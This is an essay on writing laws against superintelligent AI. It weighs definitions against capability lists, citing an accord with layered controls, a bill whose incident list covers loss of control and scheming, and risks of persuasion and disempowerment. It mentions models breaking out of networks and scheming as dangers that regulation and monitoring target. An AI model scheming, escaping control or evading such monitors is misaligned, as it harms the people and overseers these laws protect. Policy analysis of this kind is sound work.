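A law might ban running any system that exceeds the best humans in reasoning, creativity and emotional intelligence. A prosecutor charging a company under it could point out that language models beat people on written tests of emotional intelligence. The company's lawyer could reply that nobody has shown that the system can support a grieving person for a year. Both would be right about the evidence, and a court that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt would have to acquit.

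Including emotional intelligence in the definition therefore weakens this law, because a developer can avoid it by building a system that lacks that one ability. A company could deliberately train its system to be tactless, and the system would then be legal even if it could design new pathogens.

Adding conditions to a definition has a different effect if meeting the definition benefits the developer. Under OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft, AGI would have released OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, so extra conditions would have hurt OpenAI. In a ban on superintelligence, extra conditions help the developer by making the ban more lenient, which is easy to miss when people call the definition "strict".

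Courts constantly apply terms that no test can certify, such as "reasonable care", by hearing experts and then deciding. But judges can compare a careless driver with thousands of earlier drivers, and they would have no earlier superintelligences to compare with the first one. A legislature could instead require the developer to prove that its system *lacks* one of the abilities. Without a test, the developer couldn't prove this, and the rule would also count against makers of ordinary chatbots, who couldn't prove it either.

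### Regulating capabilities without the word

A law can avoid many of these problems by naming the specific things a system must not do, or the abilities that require special precautions, so that nobody has to decide whether the system is a superintelligence.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on the same day as the order, works this way despite its title. Arnold & Porter lists four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and a committee of independent directors. The controls monitor what models can do in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are supposed to stop models from breaking into computer systems. They are meant for every company that trains and deploys frontier models, so nobody has to decide whether a model is superintelligent.

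An evaluator can test whether a model breaks out of a practice network without judging whether the model is wise. The accord is voluntary, but Arnold & Porter expect that such commitments could become binding in practice through contracts, insurance policies or cases against companies that break their public promises.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a similar list of "adverse AI incidents", which includes loss of control, the risk that a foreign adversary turns a system into a weapon, and threats to critical infrastructure. CongressDocket's summary adds scheming and failed attempts at any of these. Including attempts helps with the timing problem because an attempt can serve as a warning before anyone suffers harm.

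The weakness of a list is that someone has to think of each danger beforehand. The areas that Arnold & Porter mention don't include persuasion, for example, although AI systems have already persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters in written conversations. ("Such as" leaves room to add it.)

A list also deals badly with dangers that come from breadth. The Statement on Superintelligence warns of economic obsolescence and disempowerment, which could happen if machines became better than people at nearly everything, even if no single ability looked alarming in a test. To prevent this, a legislature could try to define "nearly everything". It could also protect particular human roles, for instance by requiring a person to approve every prison sentence and every use of a nuclear weapon, however intelligent the machine recommending it.
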